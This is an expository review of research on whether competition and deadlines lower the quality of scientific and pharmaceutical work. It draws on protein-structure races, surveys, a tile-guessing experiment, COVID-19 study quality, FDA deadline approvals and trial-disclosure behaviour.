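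Hill and Stein reply that a recorded race is a poor measure of the competition scientists feared. Suppose two laboratories each believe there is a one-in-ten chance that they have a rival, and both hurry equally. If only one turns out to have a rival, comparing them shows no difference in quality, even though fear of a rival damaged the work of both.

Hill and Stein used whether a protein came from a human as an instrument, which is something that changes the threat of a rival but should not affect quality in any other way. Human proteins matter more to medicine, and they were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Their structures were also about 0.2 standard deviations worse and took about two months less. If competition explains that whole difference in quality, going from no chance of a race to certainty would lower quality by about 7 standard deviations. Hill and Stein call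 this an extreme comparison, and nothing close to it occurs in their data, so the effect of the 3.3-point increase is more meaningful.

The estimate depends on the assumption that structures of human proteins are worse solely because more teams compete to solve them. In its favour, the human proteins in the sample were slightly smaller than the others, which should have made them a little easier to solve. But they could still be harder to purify or crystallise for reasons unrelated to size. Hill and Stein looked for a second test using the next four most common organisms in the archive, but none of them predicted races well enough.

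Hill and Stein repeated the analysis with potential itself as the instrument, and the estimated effect on quality was more than twice as large. They suggest that the effect of competition may not be linear, in which case the two instruments need not give the same estimate. Hidden difficulty would also explain the discrepancy. The fall in quality among structural genomics groups was about 40 percent as large as in other laboratories, and removing that share would bring the two estimates much closer together.

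Poor measurement of the threat does not fully explain the direct comparison either, because it should shrink the differences in time and quality by the same proportion. The direct difference in time is about 8 percent of the estimate based on human proteins, while the direct difference in quality is only about 0.3 percent of the corresponding estimate. One possible reason is that Hill and Stein kept only the first release of each protein, which favours teams that won their races. Winners may be fast because they are lucky or well organised, which would exaggerate the difference in time without affecting quality.

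Hill and Stein's companion paper on scooping allows a rougher comparison in a larger set of structures from 1999 to 2017. The average resolution was about 2.32 ångströms for structures in races and 2.24 for the rest, so the racing structures were slightly worse. This comparison cannot settle whether racing lowers quality, because it does not adjust for protein size and the set includes repeat work on proteins that someone had already solved. Winners and losers of the same races had almost identical scores, as the model predicts when both teams hurry equally.

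### A survey that varied the threat at random

The archive cannot show what scientists believed about their rivals, so Hill and Stein ran an experiment in which they controlled those beliefs. They registered their plan publicly, then emailed nearly 100,000 researchers in May 2023. About 9 percent replied, and 8,237 answered all the experimental questions. Of these, 309 were structural biologists who had published structures in the archive.

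Each person imagined having preliminary results for a project. Half were told to expect to publish it in a top journal, and the other half in a medium-impact journal in their field. They then estimated the chance that another team was working on something very similar. The structural biologists estimated 72 percent for the top-journal project and 57 percent for the other, which supports the premise that important problems attract more rivals. Both estimates are far higher than the share of structures in recorded races, partly because the archive misses races in which one team gave up early.

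In a separate question, half the respondents read that there was less than a 10 percent chance that another team was working on a similar project, and the other half read that the chance was more than 90 percent. Structural biologists in the first group said they would take 17 months to finish and submit the paper, compared with 11 months in the second group.

Respondents also said which of six precautions they would take before submitting: repeating key experiments, running additional ones, checking the code, reviewing the analysis, proofreading, and reviewing the literature. Hill and Stein gave one point for yes, half a point for maybe and nothing for no. The average score was 3.4 percent lower among structural biologists who expected a rival. According to their appendix, the threat of a rival clearly reduced additional experiments and proofreading, but the changes in the other four precautions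 could have been due to chance.

With a rival, scientists therefore planned to spend about a third less time but to take almost as many precautions. They may have expected to work harder, or to skip work that adds little to quality. The list of precautions is also crude, with no item for growing a better crystal or spending another week on refinement, which are the main ways to improve a protein structure. People may also be reluctant to admit, even anonymously, that they would cut corners. The survey is good evidence that the threat of a rival makes scientists plan to finish sooner, but weaker evidence that their work gets much worse.

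Hill and Stein put the same questions to researchers in nine other fields, ranging from ecology and immunology to optics and social psychology. In every field, the threat of a rival shortened the time researchers planned to take. It also reduced precautions in ten of eleven estimates, two of which covered overlapping groups of structural biologists. A project's potential affected expectations of a rival much more among structural biologists than in other fields, so the link between importance and poor quality is probably weaker in those fields.

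### What a scooped team loses

Hill and Stein describe a close race to determine the structure of an enzyme that helps the body clear toxins. A team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, did, but Irvine deposited its structure a week before Leiden. The two structures were nearly identical. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

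Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races, involving about 5 percent of the projects in the archive over the period they studied. The published version of *Scooped!* reports losses for the scooped paper that are very close to the 2021 estimates, including 21 percent fewer citations.

Five years after being scooped, scientists were about 6 percent less likely to still be depositing structures, and their other papers received 20 percent fewer citations. The citation gap was 34 percent for novices and 16 percent for veterans. These estimates rest on the assumption that losing was mostly luck. Teams from top-50 universities won somewhat more often than they lost, so part of the difference may reflect advantages the winners already had. Hill and Stein adjusted for the characteristics they could observe.

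Reputation also affected how the two teams shared the credit. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65 percent of the pair's citations, while a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 percent, less than its rival. Coming second rather than first therefore lowered either laboratory's share by 11 percentage points, which was nearly a quarter of the little-known laboratory's winning share and about a sixth of the well-known one's. In the model, researchers hurry more when they stand to lose a larger fraction of their credit, so the pressure should be greatest on the least-known teams.

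Teams that were scooped before depositing their structure could still adapt their work. They took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams scooped at the last moment, and they tended to add more structures and analysis of what the protein does. Being scooped early sometimes led to a fuller paper because these teams could no longer be first.

### The cost of rough structures

A rough structure may be enough to show generally how a protein works, but designing a drug to fit the protein requires more detail. One published guideline (Anderson 2003) calls for a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better and an R-free of 0.25 or lower. Hill and Stein report that about 35 percent of the structures from university and company laboratories missed the resolution threshold, and about 45 percent missed the R-free threshold. Racing did not cause all of these failures, since some structures would have missed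 the thresholds however long the team had worked.

Hill and Stein also matched the structures to a database of drugs and found that fewer drugs target proteins whose structures fall short of these thresholds. This fits the idea that poor structures hold back drug development, but drug companies' interest in a protein may also lead to better structures. For each protein, Hill and Stein used the best structure that anyone had deposited. Proteins that interest drug companies get more attempts at solving their structures, so the best one is likely to be better.

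Other scientists eventually made up much of the lost quality. For the most important proteins, the first structure was more than half a standard deviation worse than Hill and Stein would expect from a structural genomics group. The gap is about three quarters smaller when the best later structure of each protein is used instead.

These repairs were expensive because they usually required a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimated the cost of racing by multiplying the number of repeat structures by $120,000, the estimated cost of reproducing a typical structure. Their strictest count includes only repeats that fully improved on the original and gives about $2.3 billion since 1971. Counting every repeat gives $6.6 billion. Allowing for costs of $80,000 to $160,000 per structure widens the range to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

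Hill and Stein offer these figures only as an order of magnitude, and even that is questionable. Scientists solve a protein again for many reasons, and some later projects mentioned in *Scooped!* show the protein bound to a different molecule. Such work would go ahead even if the original structure were excellent, so the $6.6 billion includes spending that racing did not cause. The strict count is more convincing, but a later structure may also be better because equipment improved. Hill and Stein also acknowledge that an earlier structure can make the next one cheaper to solve. The figures are better read as spending on repeat work, of which racing caused an unknown share.

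They call the estimate conservative because it leaves out the harm from waiting for a better structure. When someone improved a structure, the first improvement came after 3.1 years on average, and the best version after 4.1 years. Competition made the original structure available little more than four months sooner, even by the larger of their estimates. Researchers who could use a rough structure gained those months, but a drug designer who needed an accurate one could have waited years longer for it.

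## Evidence from other sciences: surveys, experiments and pandemic research

Hill and Stein's test is hard to repeat in other sciences because few of them grade finished work as the protein archive does. Laboratory games can show that a rival causes people to stop early, but the players are not doing science. Studies of real research seldom separate the effect of rivals from other differences between groups of researchers.

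### A guessing game with a rival

The clearest causal evidence comes from an experiment by Tiokhin and Derex, *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*. They gave 260 students at Arizona State University 20 minutes to work through a series of grids, each with 25 black tiles that hid either yellow or blue. For each grid, students guessed which colour was more common, earning 15 cents if they were right and losing 15 cents if they were wrong. Before guessing, they could turn over as many tiles as they liked, at one per second. If a student turned over six yellow tiles and one blue, for example, there was an 88 percent chance that yellow was the right answer. Turning over more tiles would make a student surer but leave time for fewer grids.

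Some students played alone. Others played against the recorded guesses of an earlier student who had played alone, and they earned nothing on a grid if that student had already got it right. Students with a rival turned over 3.7 fewer tiles per grid, and their guesses were right 7 percentage points less often.

In another version, students had to solve a sum before turning over each tile, so they could now beat a rival by doing the sums faster, without losing accuracy. There was no sign that they worked faster. They again turned over fewer tiles, and their accuracy fell by the same 7 points. In this game, then, students facing rivals sped up by leaving work undone rather than by working harder. But earlier experiments had found that competition makes people work harder. Tiokhin and Derex suggest that their students took the easier of two ways to win, or that the sums were too simple for anyone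 to speed up much.

A journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the main experiment began, so the researchers could not choose their analysis to suit the results. The study's weakness is how it assigned rivals. A student faced one whenever an earlier player was available as an opponent, so everyone in the first session played alone. This seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, but random assignment would have removed the doubt.

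The rules also gave players a reason to be careful, one that scientists may lack. If p is a player's chance of being right and q is the rival's, a player who guesses first can expect 2p − 1 points, which is a loss when p is below one half. A player who guesses second can expect (1 − q)(2p − 1). Against a careful rival who is right 90 percent of the time, guessing second reduces the expected reward by 90 percent, so a player does better to guess just before the rival.

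Against a rival who rushes, however, the best response is to wait. Suppose that 15 of the 25 tiles are yellow and the rival guesses after seeing one tile, which gives a 60 percent chance of being right. A player who guesses at the same moment on the same evidence can expect 0.2 points. A player who turns over every tile and guesses last can expect 0.4, because the rival is wrong 40 percent of the time and leaves the reward unclaimed.

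Science resembles this only where someone checks the first answer before giving credit for it. *Rivals in the dark* describes a game in which a rival's haste is more dangerous. Players choose between uncertain options, and a rival may take the better one while they are still gathering information. Simulations showed that a player who expects rivals to choose quickly should search very little, and real players did cut their searches drastically. One player's haste then gives the others a reason to hurry, as in Hill and Stein's model.

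The tile game supports the premises that rivals make people stop earlier and that stopping earlier lowers quality. It doesn't test whether important problems attract more rivals, since every grid was worth the same and nobody could choose which to work on. Scientists can also leave a crowded problem for one with fewer rivals. On the other hand, players lost as much for a wrong guess as they gained for a right one, and Tiokhin and Derex argue that scientists usually lose less for a false finding than they gain for a true one. If so, the pressure to publish too early could be stronger in science than in the game.

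Hill and Stein's survey suggests that rivals affect timing in many fields, but it asked only about plans for imaginary projects.

### Careless laboratories that publish more

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, describe how competition for posts and grants could lower research quality even if nobody cheats or rushes to beat a rival. Young researchers learn their methods from the laboratories that train them. If universities hire the people with the most publications, the laboratories that publish most will train more of the next generation, and their methods will spread. Careless methods can spread this way if they produce more papers, even if nobody realizes that carelessness is why they succeed.

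Their model has 100 laboratories testing new hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Laboratories differ in effort, e, which runs from 1 to 100 and measures how hard they try to avoid false positives (results that appear to confirm a false hypothesis). Greater effort makes each study take longer. The chance that a laboratory starts a study in a given period is

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

and the chance that it "confirms" a false hypothesis is

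α = W / [1 + (1 − W)e]

where W is its chance of detecting a true one. Journals in the model publish every positive result from a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

The table applies these formulas to two laboratories that both detect 80 percent of true effects. Their two levels of effort are the ones Smaldino and McElreath used in a simplified version of their model. The numbers of papers are calculated from the formulas.

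| | Careful laboratory (e = 75) | Careless laboratory (e = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a study in each period | 0.625 | 0.765 |
| Chance of confirming a false hypothesis | 5% | 20% |
| Papers published in 100 periods | 7.8 | 19.9 |
| Papers whose finding is true | 5.0 | 6.1 |

The careless laboratory publishes two and a half times as many papers, and more than two-thirds of them are wrong. It runs only 22 percent more studies, so most of its advantage comes from false positives, which journals accept as readily as true findings. This problem differs from haste, in which errors are only a side effect of finishing sooner.

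In each period of the full simulation, an old laboratory closed and a productive one founded a new laboratory with nearly the same methods. Over many generations, effort fell steadily and false discoveries increased.

Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat each other's studies. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned it. Effort still collapsed, though more slowly when half of all studies were replications. In their simplified model, enough replication makes the average careful laboratory do better than the average careless one, but some careless laboratories are lucky enough never to be caught. These get the highest scores and therefore train the most successors, so carelessness still spreads.

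The result depends on journals rejecting every new negative finding and on employers judging scientists almost entirely by how many papers they publish. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that careers also depend on the importance of a scientist's topic, the quality of the work and the esteem of colleagues, which in some fields may be enough to keep standards up. The model also treats all new findings as equally important, so it predicts worse work across a field, but not that the worst work will be on the most important problems.

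Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011, as evidence that something like this has happened. On average, the studies had a 24 percent chance of detecting a small effect, with no sign of improvement despite repeated appeals for larger samples. One would expect this if poor methods had taken over long ago, but also if researchers misunderstood statistics or could not afford more participants. Smaldino and McElreath do not claim that the evidence is conclusive.

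### Longer publication lists

Scientists starting their careers have longer publication lists than they used to. Smaldino and McElreath cite figures from the CNRS, France's national research centre, where newly hired evolutionary biologists had an average of 12.5 papers in 2005 and 22 in 2013. This increase alone doesn't show that each paper now gets less care.

A more innocent explanation, given in Leibel (2026), *More Papers, Not More Output*, is that papers have more authors. If ten researchers who would each have written one paper alone work in pairs and produce the same ten papers, each can list two papers instead of one.

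To see how much of the growth this explains, Leibel examined the first ten years of publications by 90,735 researchers, who worked mainly in North America, western Europe, Australia and New Zealand and started publishing between 1996 and 2015. Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors, giving the largest share to the first author and the next largest to the last, then added up each researcher's shares. The table compares researchers who started in 1996–1999 with those who started in 2011–2014.

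| Field | Papers per researcher | Authors per paper | Output after dividing credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and materials science | +46% | +62% | +8% |
| Earth and environmental science | +39% | +46% | −4% |
| Engineering | +44% | +47% | −3% |
| Health sciences | +40% | +56% | +1% |
| Life sciences | +22% | +39% | −9% |

When Leibel repeated the analysis in 16 ways, with different databases and rules for sharing credit, no field showed a reliable increase in output and the life sciences showed a reliable fall. A 2016 study by Fanelli and Larivière also found no increase in adjusted output among scientists who began publishing between 1900 and 1998.

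A longer list of papers is therefore poor evidence that a researcher is cutting corners. However, Leibel did not measure the quality of the papers, and acknowledges that scientists may still be splitting their results into thinner ones. The study also compared averages across years, so it cannot rule out Smaldino and McElreath's mechanism, which depends on careless laboratories publishing more than careful ones in the same year. If careless methods had been spreading since the 1990s, average output should have risen, but a publishable paper may also have come to require more work, which would have hidden the change.

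### Signs of pressure in published papers

Researchers can also look for an effect by comparing places where scientists publish a lot with places where they publish less. Fanelli (2010), in *Do Pressures to Publish Increase Scientists' Bias?*, took a large random sample of papers from the United States and recorded whether each supported the hypothesis it tested. Positive results were more common in papers from states that produced more academic papers per head. The link became stronger after adjusting for research spending per head and study features.

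This fits the idea that researchers under pressure find ways to produce the positive results that journals prefer. But a state's output is a very indirect measure of the pressure its scientists feel. Researchers in productive states may also choose better hypotheses or run studies more capable of confirming them, and either would legitimately raise the share of positive results.

Journals also published mostly positive results long before today's competition for academic jobs. According to *Publication bias in the social sciences since 1959*, a study by Sterling in the 1950s found statistically significant results in more than 97 percent of roughly 300 psychology articles. He found much the same about thirty years later. Competition may have added to this bias, but it can hardly be the sole cause, and the share was already too high to rise much.

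Fanelli's later work gives less support to the idea that pressure corrupts science. Leibel cites a 2015 study by Fanelli, Costas and Larivière whose title states that misconduct policies, academic culture and career stage affect scientific integrity, but pressures to publish do not. This is evidence against the claim that publication pressure drives scientists to misconduct, but it is much weaker evidence about rushed work, which need not involve misconduct.

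### What scientists say about themselves

Scientists often blame competition for careless work. In focus groups run by Anderson and colleagues (2007), which Tiokhin and Derex cite, early- and mid-career researchers acknowledged that competition gave them an incentive to be careless. *Questionable research practices among Italian research psychologists* mentions a study which found that economists who feel more pressure to publish are also more likely to admit to practices their field does not accept.

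Asking researchers is the most direct way to learn whether they feel competitive pressure, but their explanations of their own conduct are less reliable. Someone who has cut corners may prefer to blame the system, which would produce a link between reported pressure and bad practice even if pressure had no effect. Others may be too embarrassed to admit bad practice, which would make the harm look smaller than it is. A focus group cannot show how common careless work is or whether the same people would have been more careful without competition.

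The astronomer who said his group had sometimes published an observation or two too soon gave a more useful answer than most, because he named the missing work. But he was speaking in a study of how performance indicators affect research, and a group that needs another paper for its next evaluation may publish early even if nobody else is observing the same object. The same could be true of the doctoral student whose supervisor wanted papers faster. Their accounts are good evidence of pressure to publish, but they do not show that fear of being scooped caused it.

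### COVID-19 research in a hurry

The COVID-19 pandemic is close to an extreme case of the problem. The subject was clearly important, and a great many teams studied it at once and worked very fast. Jung, Di Santo and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research*, searched medical databases up to 14 May 2020 and found 9,895 papers after removing duplicates.

They assessed 686 clinical studies from this search and matched 539 of them to a paper with the same type of design that the same journal had published about a year earlier. Journals took a median of 13 days to accept the COVID-19 papers and 110 days to accept the earlier ones.

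The COVID-19 papers also had weaker methods than the earlier papers. Case series, which describe a run of patients without a comparison group, averaged 3.3 out of 5 on a checklist of sound methods, compared with 4.3 for the earlier papers. Cohort studies, which compare groups of patients over time, averaged 5.8 out of 8, compared with 7.1. Among studies of diagnostic tests, 23 percent of the COVID-19 papers had a low risk of bias, about half the share among the earlier papers.

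The widest gap in both case series and cohort studies was in whether researchers had followed patients for long enough. Only 57 percent of the COVID-19 case series had sufficient follow-up, compared with 97 percent of the earlier ones. Follow-up length accounts for about 40 percent of the difference in scores for case series and about 30 percent for cohort studies. Nobody could have followed patients for a year when the disease was only a few months old. Researchers could have waited, but doctors needed information about the disease in the meantime. The remaining differences are harder to excuse, since they include how researchers selected patients and how they determined patients' outcomes.

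Jung and colleagues matched papers by journal and design but did not adjust for other differences, such as region. About 70 percent of the COVID-19 papers came from Asia and Oceania, compared with 31 percent of the earlier papers. The time a journal takes to accept a paper starts only when the team submits its work, so it does not measure maturation time. Among the COVID-19 papers, case series and cohort studies that journals accepted faster tended to score lower. Hurried reviewers may have let weak papers through, which would lower the quality of the literature even if the research teams had taken as much care as usual.

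*Following the science?* (Quinn, Burton and colleagues, 2021) avoids some of these difficulties by comparing COVID-19 research with other research from the same months in four leading medical journals (*The BMJ*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*). Of the COVID-19 papers, 33 percent had a low risk of bias, compared with 73 percent of the others.

This is partly because the two groups of papers used different methods. Randomised trials made up 11 percent of the COVID-19 papers and 53 percent of the rest. But a large gap remained after Quinn and colleagues adjusted for study design and journal. Among observational studies alone, 32 percent of the COVID-19 papers had a low risk of bias, compared with 61 percent of the others. The typical COVID-19 paper had 96 participants and four weeks of follow-up, while the typical paper on another subject had 815 participants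 and a year of follow-up. Journals later corrected or retracted seven of the 54 COVID-19 papers and none of the others, although the COVID-19 papers probably had far more readers looking for mistakes.

#### Trials that were planned as well as usual

A study of trial registrations found evidence to the contrary. Smith, DeVito and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics*, compared 818 registered trials of COVID-19 drugs and vaccines with 844 trials of treatments for other conditions, all registered before the pandemic. More of the COVID-19 trials had a control group (87 compared with 75 percent) and assigned patients at random (82 compared with 70 percent).

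The COVID-19 trials lose most of this advantage when compared with earlier trials for similar conditions, such as pneumonia and influenza. Of those earlier trials, 88 percent had a control group and 83 percent assigned patients at random. Sixty-one percent concealed from patients or researchers who was receiving which treatment, compared with 45 percent of the COVID-19 trials. These are raw percentages, and Smith and colleagues call their overall findings inconclusive. Still, the figures give little support to the view that the pandemic made researchers abandon the basic rules of trial design.

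This is compatible with the poor quality that the other two teams found. Jung and colleagues assessed only six randomised trials among their 686 studies, so they mostly judged a different kind of research. A registration also records what a team intends to do. A team can promise random assignment before recruiting anyone and still recruit too few patients, lose track of them or analyse the results badly. If hurry mostly harms the later stages of a project, registrations would not show it.

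### Urgency and rivalry

None of the three pandemic studies measured whether researchers feared being scooped. Even teams without rivals had good reason to hurry, because patients were dying while doctors waited for evidence. Researchers new to the field and limited knowledge of the disease could also have lowered quality. The pandemic therefore shows that important research can be both fast and poor, but not how much of the harm came from competition.

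Research on hydroxychloroquine, an antimalarial drug, shows how hard it is to separate the effects of urgency from those of rivalry. Early reports based on little data suggested that the drug helped COVID-19 patients. Jung and colleagues report that a single registry listed 230 COVID-19 trials involving it by 30 June 2020. Later studies failed to confirm the benefit. When the public urgently needs an answer, a few large trials would usually serve it better than hundreds of separate ones. Each team's desire for its own result could explain the duplication, but so could the difficulty of organising joint trials between hospitals and countries in an emergency.

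Urgency also does not always require less thorough research. Jung and colleagues point to RECOVERY and ACTT-1, two major trials of COVID-19 treatments, whose teams released their findings through preprints and press announcements. This avoided the wait for journal publication without cutting anything from the trials.

A better test would compare COVID-19 questions that were equally urgent but attracted different numbers of teams. If quality was lower on the crowded questions, rivalry would be a more likely cause. Researchers could also look at what teams did after they published. A team that released four weeks of follow-up because doctors needed it has much more reason to keep following the same patients and report again than a team that mainly wanted to be first.

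## Evidence from firms: drug development under deadlines and rivalry

Being first to market helps a drug company, but the reward comes from sales, and a later drug can outsell earlier ones. Lipitor was the fifth statin (a type of cholesterol-lowering drug) to reach American patients, and it became the best-selling drug in the world.

Time matters to a drug company mainly because its patent normally expires 20 years after filing. Companies usually file before they test a drug in people. If testing and review then take 12 years, the company has only eight years in which nobody else may sell a copy, although extensions can restore some of the lost time. A company therefore has a reason to hurry even when no rival is working on a similar drug.

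Companies also need a regulator's approval before they can sell a drug. They test its safety in Phase 1 trials, look for signs that it works in Phase 2, and seek firm proof in large Phase 3 trials. They then apply to an agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sometimes with 100,000 pages of material. The FDA approves about 60 percent of applications. A careless trial can cost a company everything it has spent on the drug, which should discourage the kinds of carelessness that the agency can detect.

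Economic theory still predicts that competing firms will rush. *Distributional Competition* (2026) models a patent race in which each firm chooses how its chances of a breakthrough are spread over time. In the model, each firm is at least as likely to have succeeded by any given date as a planner acting for society would want. This result is about the timing of breakthroughs and doesn't address how carefully firms develop them.

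Most of the evidence on quality in drug development comes from firms and regulators that hurried for reasons other than competition. It can therefore show how haste affects quality, but not whether competition causes haste.

### The patent clock

Budish, Roin and Williams, in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (2015), looked for an effect of fixed patent terms on cancer research. Trials of drugs for late-stage cancer are short, because researchers soon learn whether the patients live longer. Trials of drugs that treat early-stage cancer or prevent cancer take much longer. A company that files a patent just before a trial can expect up to 15 years of protected sales if the trial takes five years, but only up to five if it takes 15.

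Budish and colleagues found that private investment favored shorter projects over long ones. They give two possible reasons. Companies may care less about distant profits than society does, and the fixed patent term reduces protected sales on long projects for even the most patient company.

One remedy they analyse is judging drugs by surrogate endpoints, which are early signs of benefit such as a shrinking tumour. This makes trials shorter, but a drug can shrink tumours without helping patients live longer, so a poorly chosen endpoint would lower the quality of the research. They also consider research subsidies and changes to patents.

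The study measures how impatience and limited patent terms affect which projects companies choose. It does not measure rivalry or how well companies carry out their projects. Still, it complicates the premise that important problems attract the most rivals. Preventing a cancer can save more years of life than treating it late, yet prevention attracts too little private money. Companies respond to the income they expect from a drug, which can differ greatly from its importance to patients.

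### Drugs licensed in a hurry

Large drug companies get more than a third of their new drugs by buying the rights from other firms, often small biotechnology startups. This is normally slow work. A company may screen candidates from 80 to 100 firms to find one or two worth pursuing, then spend a year or more checking the science and negotiating a contract.

A sudden setback can make a drug company hurry. After Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib failed in Phase 3, the chief executive promised to put more effort into licensing. Five months later, the company announced a deal for another cardiovascular drug.

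Hermosilla (2020), in *Negative Shocks May Hit Twice in Pharmaceutical Development*, studied whether the licensing deals that drug companies make after a Phase 3 failure turn out badly. He followed 20 of the largest companies from 2000 to 2015, a period that included about 400 such failures. The exact date of a failure is close to random because it depends on things like how fast a trial recruits patients. Licensing roughly doubled in the year after a failure, and drugs licensed in that year were about 10 percent less likely to reach the market than drugs licensed at other times.

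The size of the rush to license is uncertain. In an earlier draft, *Reactive Outsourcing of Technological Innovations* (2018), Hermosilla estimated that licensing rose by almost 50 percent among the companies that reacted, but not all companies did. Larger companies reacted more, and the companies most likely to react were also the most likely to be harmed by doing so.

The published version, *Rushed Innovation* (2021), tentatively attributes the failures to contract negotiations between the two firms, the last stage of licensing. The startup's scientists usually have to keep working on the drug after the sale, so a contract that leaves terms unsettled can lead to disputes that end the project. Another explanation is that a company with a gap in its pipeline knowingly accepts a riskier drug, which would fail more often even if the company checked it as carefully as usual.

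Hermosilla measured haste among companies trying to replace a drug they had lost. These companies might have rushed just as much without a competitor.

### Approvals just before a deadline

Deadlines can hurry regulators too. In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no effective time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that patients were waiting too long. Congress then passed a law under which drug companies pay fees that fund more reviewers. In return, the FDA aims to decide 90 percent of applications on time. The limit for most drugs was 12 months at first and later 10. The limit is six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments.

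Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals bunched just before the FDA's review deadlines. Among priority drugs still under review, the approval rate was eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the bunching moved too, which shows that the deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions.

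Whether review deadlines made the FDA's approval decisions worse has been in dispute since Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in 2008. The paper reported that 14 percent of drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. A severe problem meant that the drug left the market or received a black-box warning, the FDA's strongest safety label.

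The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an FDA official also said that the vast majority of new drugs gain approval at or just before a deadline. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said that the FDA had missed many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of 226 others. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed cases make a considerable difference.

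Carpenter's 2012 study found the link again in 337 drugs. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about three times the odds of a new black-box warning and about seven times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggest this may be because reviewers facing a deadline cut short their final discussions of what the label should say and how to manage the drug's risks.

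Later studies did not settle the matter:

- Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found no link between the timing of a review and later safety problems in 219 drugs. They used an internal FDA database, and one of them was Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had challenged Carpenter's original figures.
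- A *JAMA* study of 222 drugs from the same year did find more safety problems after approvals near a deadline. As Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports, it also counted milder FDA safety notices, which made up almost half of the problems it recorded.

Another weakness of the comparison is that some drugs miss the deadline because the FDA asks for more data and reviews them a second time. If those drugs turn out safer, the extra review may be the reason, and the drugs approved on time may have had a normal review.

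Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues also found no harm in a broader comparison, *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, where the rate of black-box warnings did not differ significantly between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. But besides setting deadlines, the law brought in money for more reviewers, who could have made up for the damage done by rushing.

Schick and colleagues found that priority drugs were about 3.5 times as likely as others to receive a new black-box warning. This is consistent with the claim that important work gets less care, since the FDA reviews the most promising drugs fastest. However, priority drugs are often the first of their kind, so they may carry more unknown risks regardless of review length.

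All of these studies measure how a deadline affects the inspector, so they do not show that competition between companies leads to worse drugs.

### The December rush

The timing of approvals offers a cleaner test of the effects of haste, because the time of year should have little to do with a drug's safety. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined several decades of approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia. December accounted for 15 percent of approvals in the United States and 21 percent elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8 percent expected if regulators spread approvals evenly over the year.

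Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea. No official target explains this pattern, and the FDA's financial year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think that officials like to finish pending work before a break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of harmful side effects than comparable drugs approved in other months. Reports per drug were higher in years when regulators left more of their approvals until December.

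Cohen and colleagues tested two other explanations. Regulators might save their hardest cases for the end of the year, but the December drugs were no more novel than the rest. Companies might time risky applications to get a hurried review. If so, drugs due for a decision in December should have had more reports, but they did not.

The reports measure danger only roughly, because popular drugs attract more of them. The December gap remained after an adjustment for how widely Americans used each drug. In the main comparison, though, the American estimate was only weakly significant, while the European one was stronger.

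Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. Even for the lower figure, they assume that the suspected drug caused each reported death and that an unhurried review would have prevented all of the excess deaths. They also could not count the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. If regulators are usually too cautious, a quicker review might do more good than harm.

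The study concerns an informal deadline that officials set for themselves. It is good evidence that cutting a review short lowers its quality, but it does not show how rivalry affects quality.

### Rivals and the reporting of trials

Rivalry itself has a clearer effect on what companies tell the public about their trials. Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, found that companies in more competitive markets were less likely to publish trial results voluntarily. They favor secrecy because a published result can help a competitor. Doctors then have less evidence, even if the company ran the trial well.

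Rathee, Malik and Salandra studied results that companies must disclose by law. Rotterdam School of Management (2025) reports that some companies under competitive pressure raced to disclose before their rivals, edited a trial's objectives after the trial ended, or published papers with a positive tone to support their results. Clinical Insider's *Competition shapes how sponsors comply with trial disclosure rules* (2025) adds that competition led to more extensive changes in the objectives.

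Editing a trial's objectives afterwards can make a failure look like a success. Suppose a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of appearing to work on any one measure of health. The chance of a false success stays at 5 percent if the company names one measure in advance, but rises to 64 percent if it can choose the best of 20 unrelated measures after seeing the data. Some edits are innocent corrections, so the number of changes does not show how many trials were misleading.

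These two studies test the claim more directly than the rest because they measure rivalry. But they concern how companies report results, and a company that publishes sooner has not necessarily run a shorter trial. They also compare settings by how competitive they are, without comparing drugs by importance. The University of Bath's *Navigating competition in pharmaceutical R&D disclosures* suggests that automatically matching registered trials to the papers about them would limit companies' ability to manipulate the tone of publications.

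### How rivals can improve a company's decisions

A competitor's failure can also save a company from wasting years on a bad drug. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, found that companies became more than twice as likely to end their own project after a rival's project failed, if the rival had been using the same technology to treat the same disease. Most of this response came from learning that the approach might not work, even though the rival's failure also gave companies a chance to capture the market.

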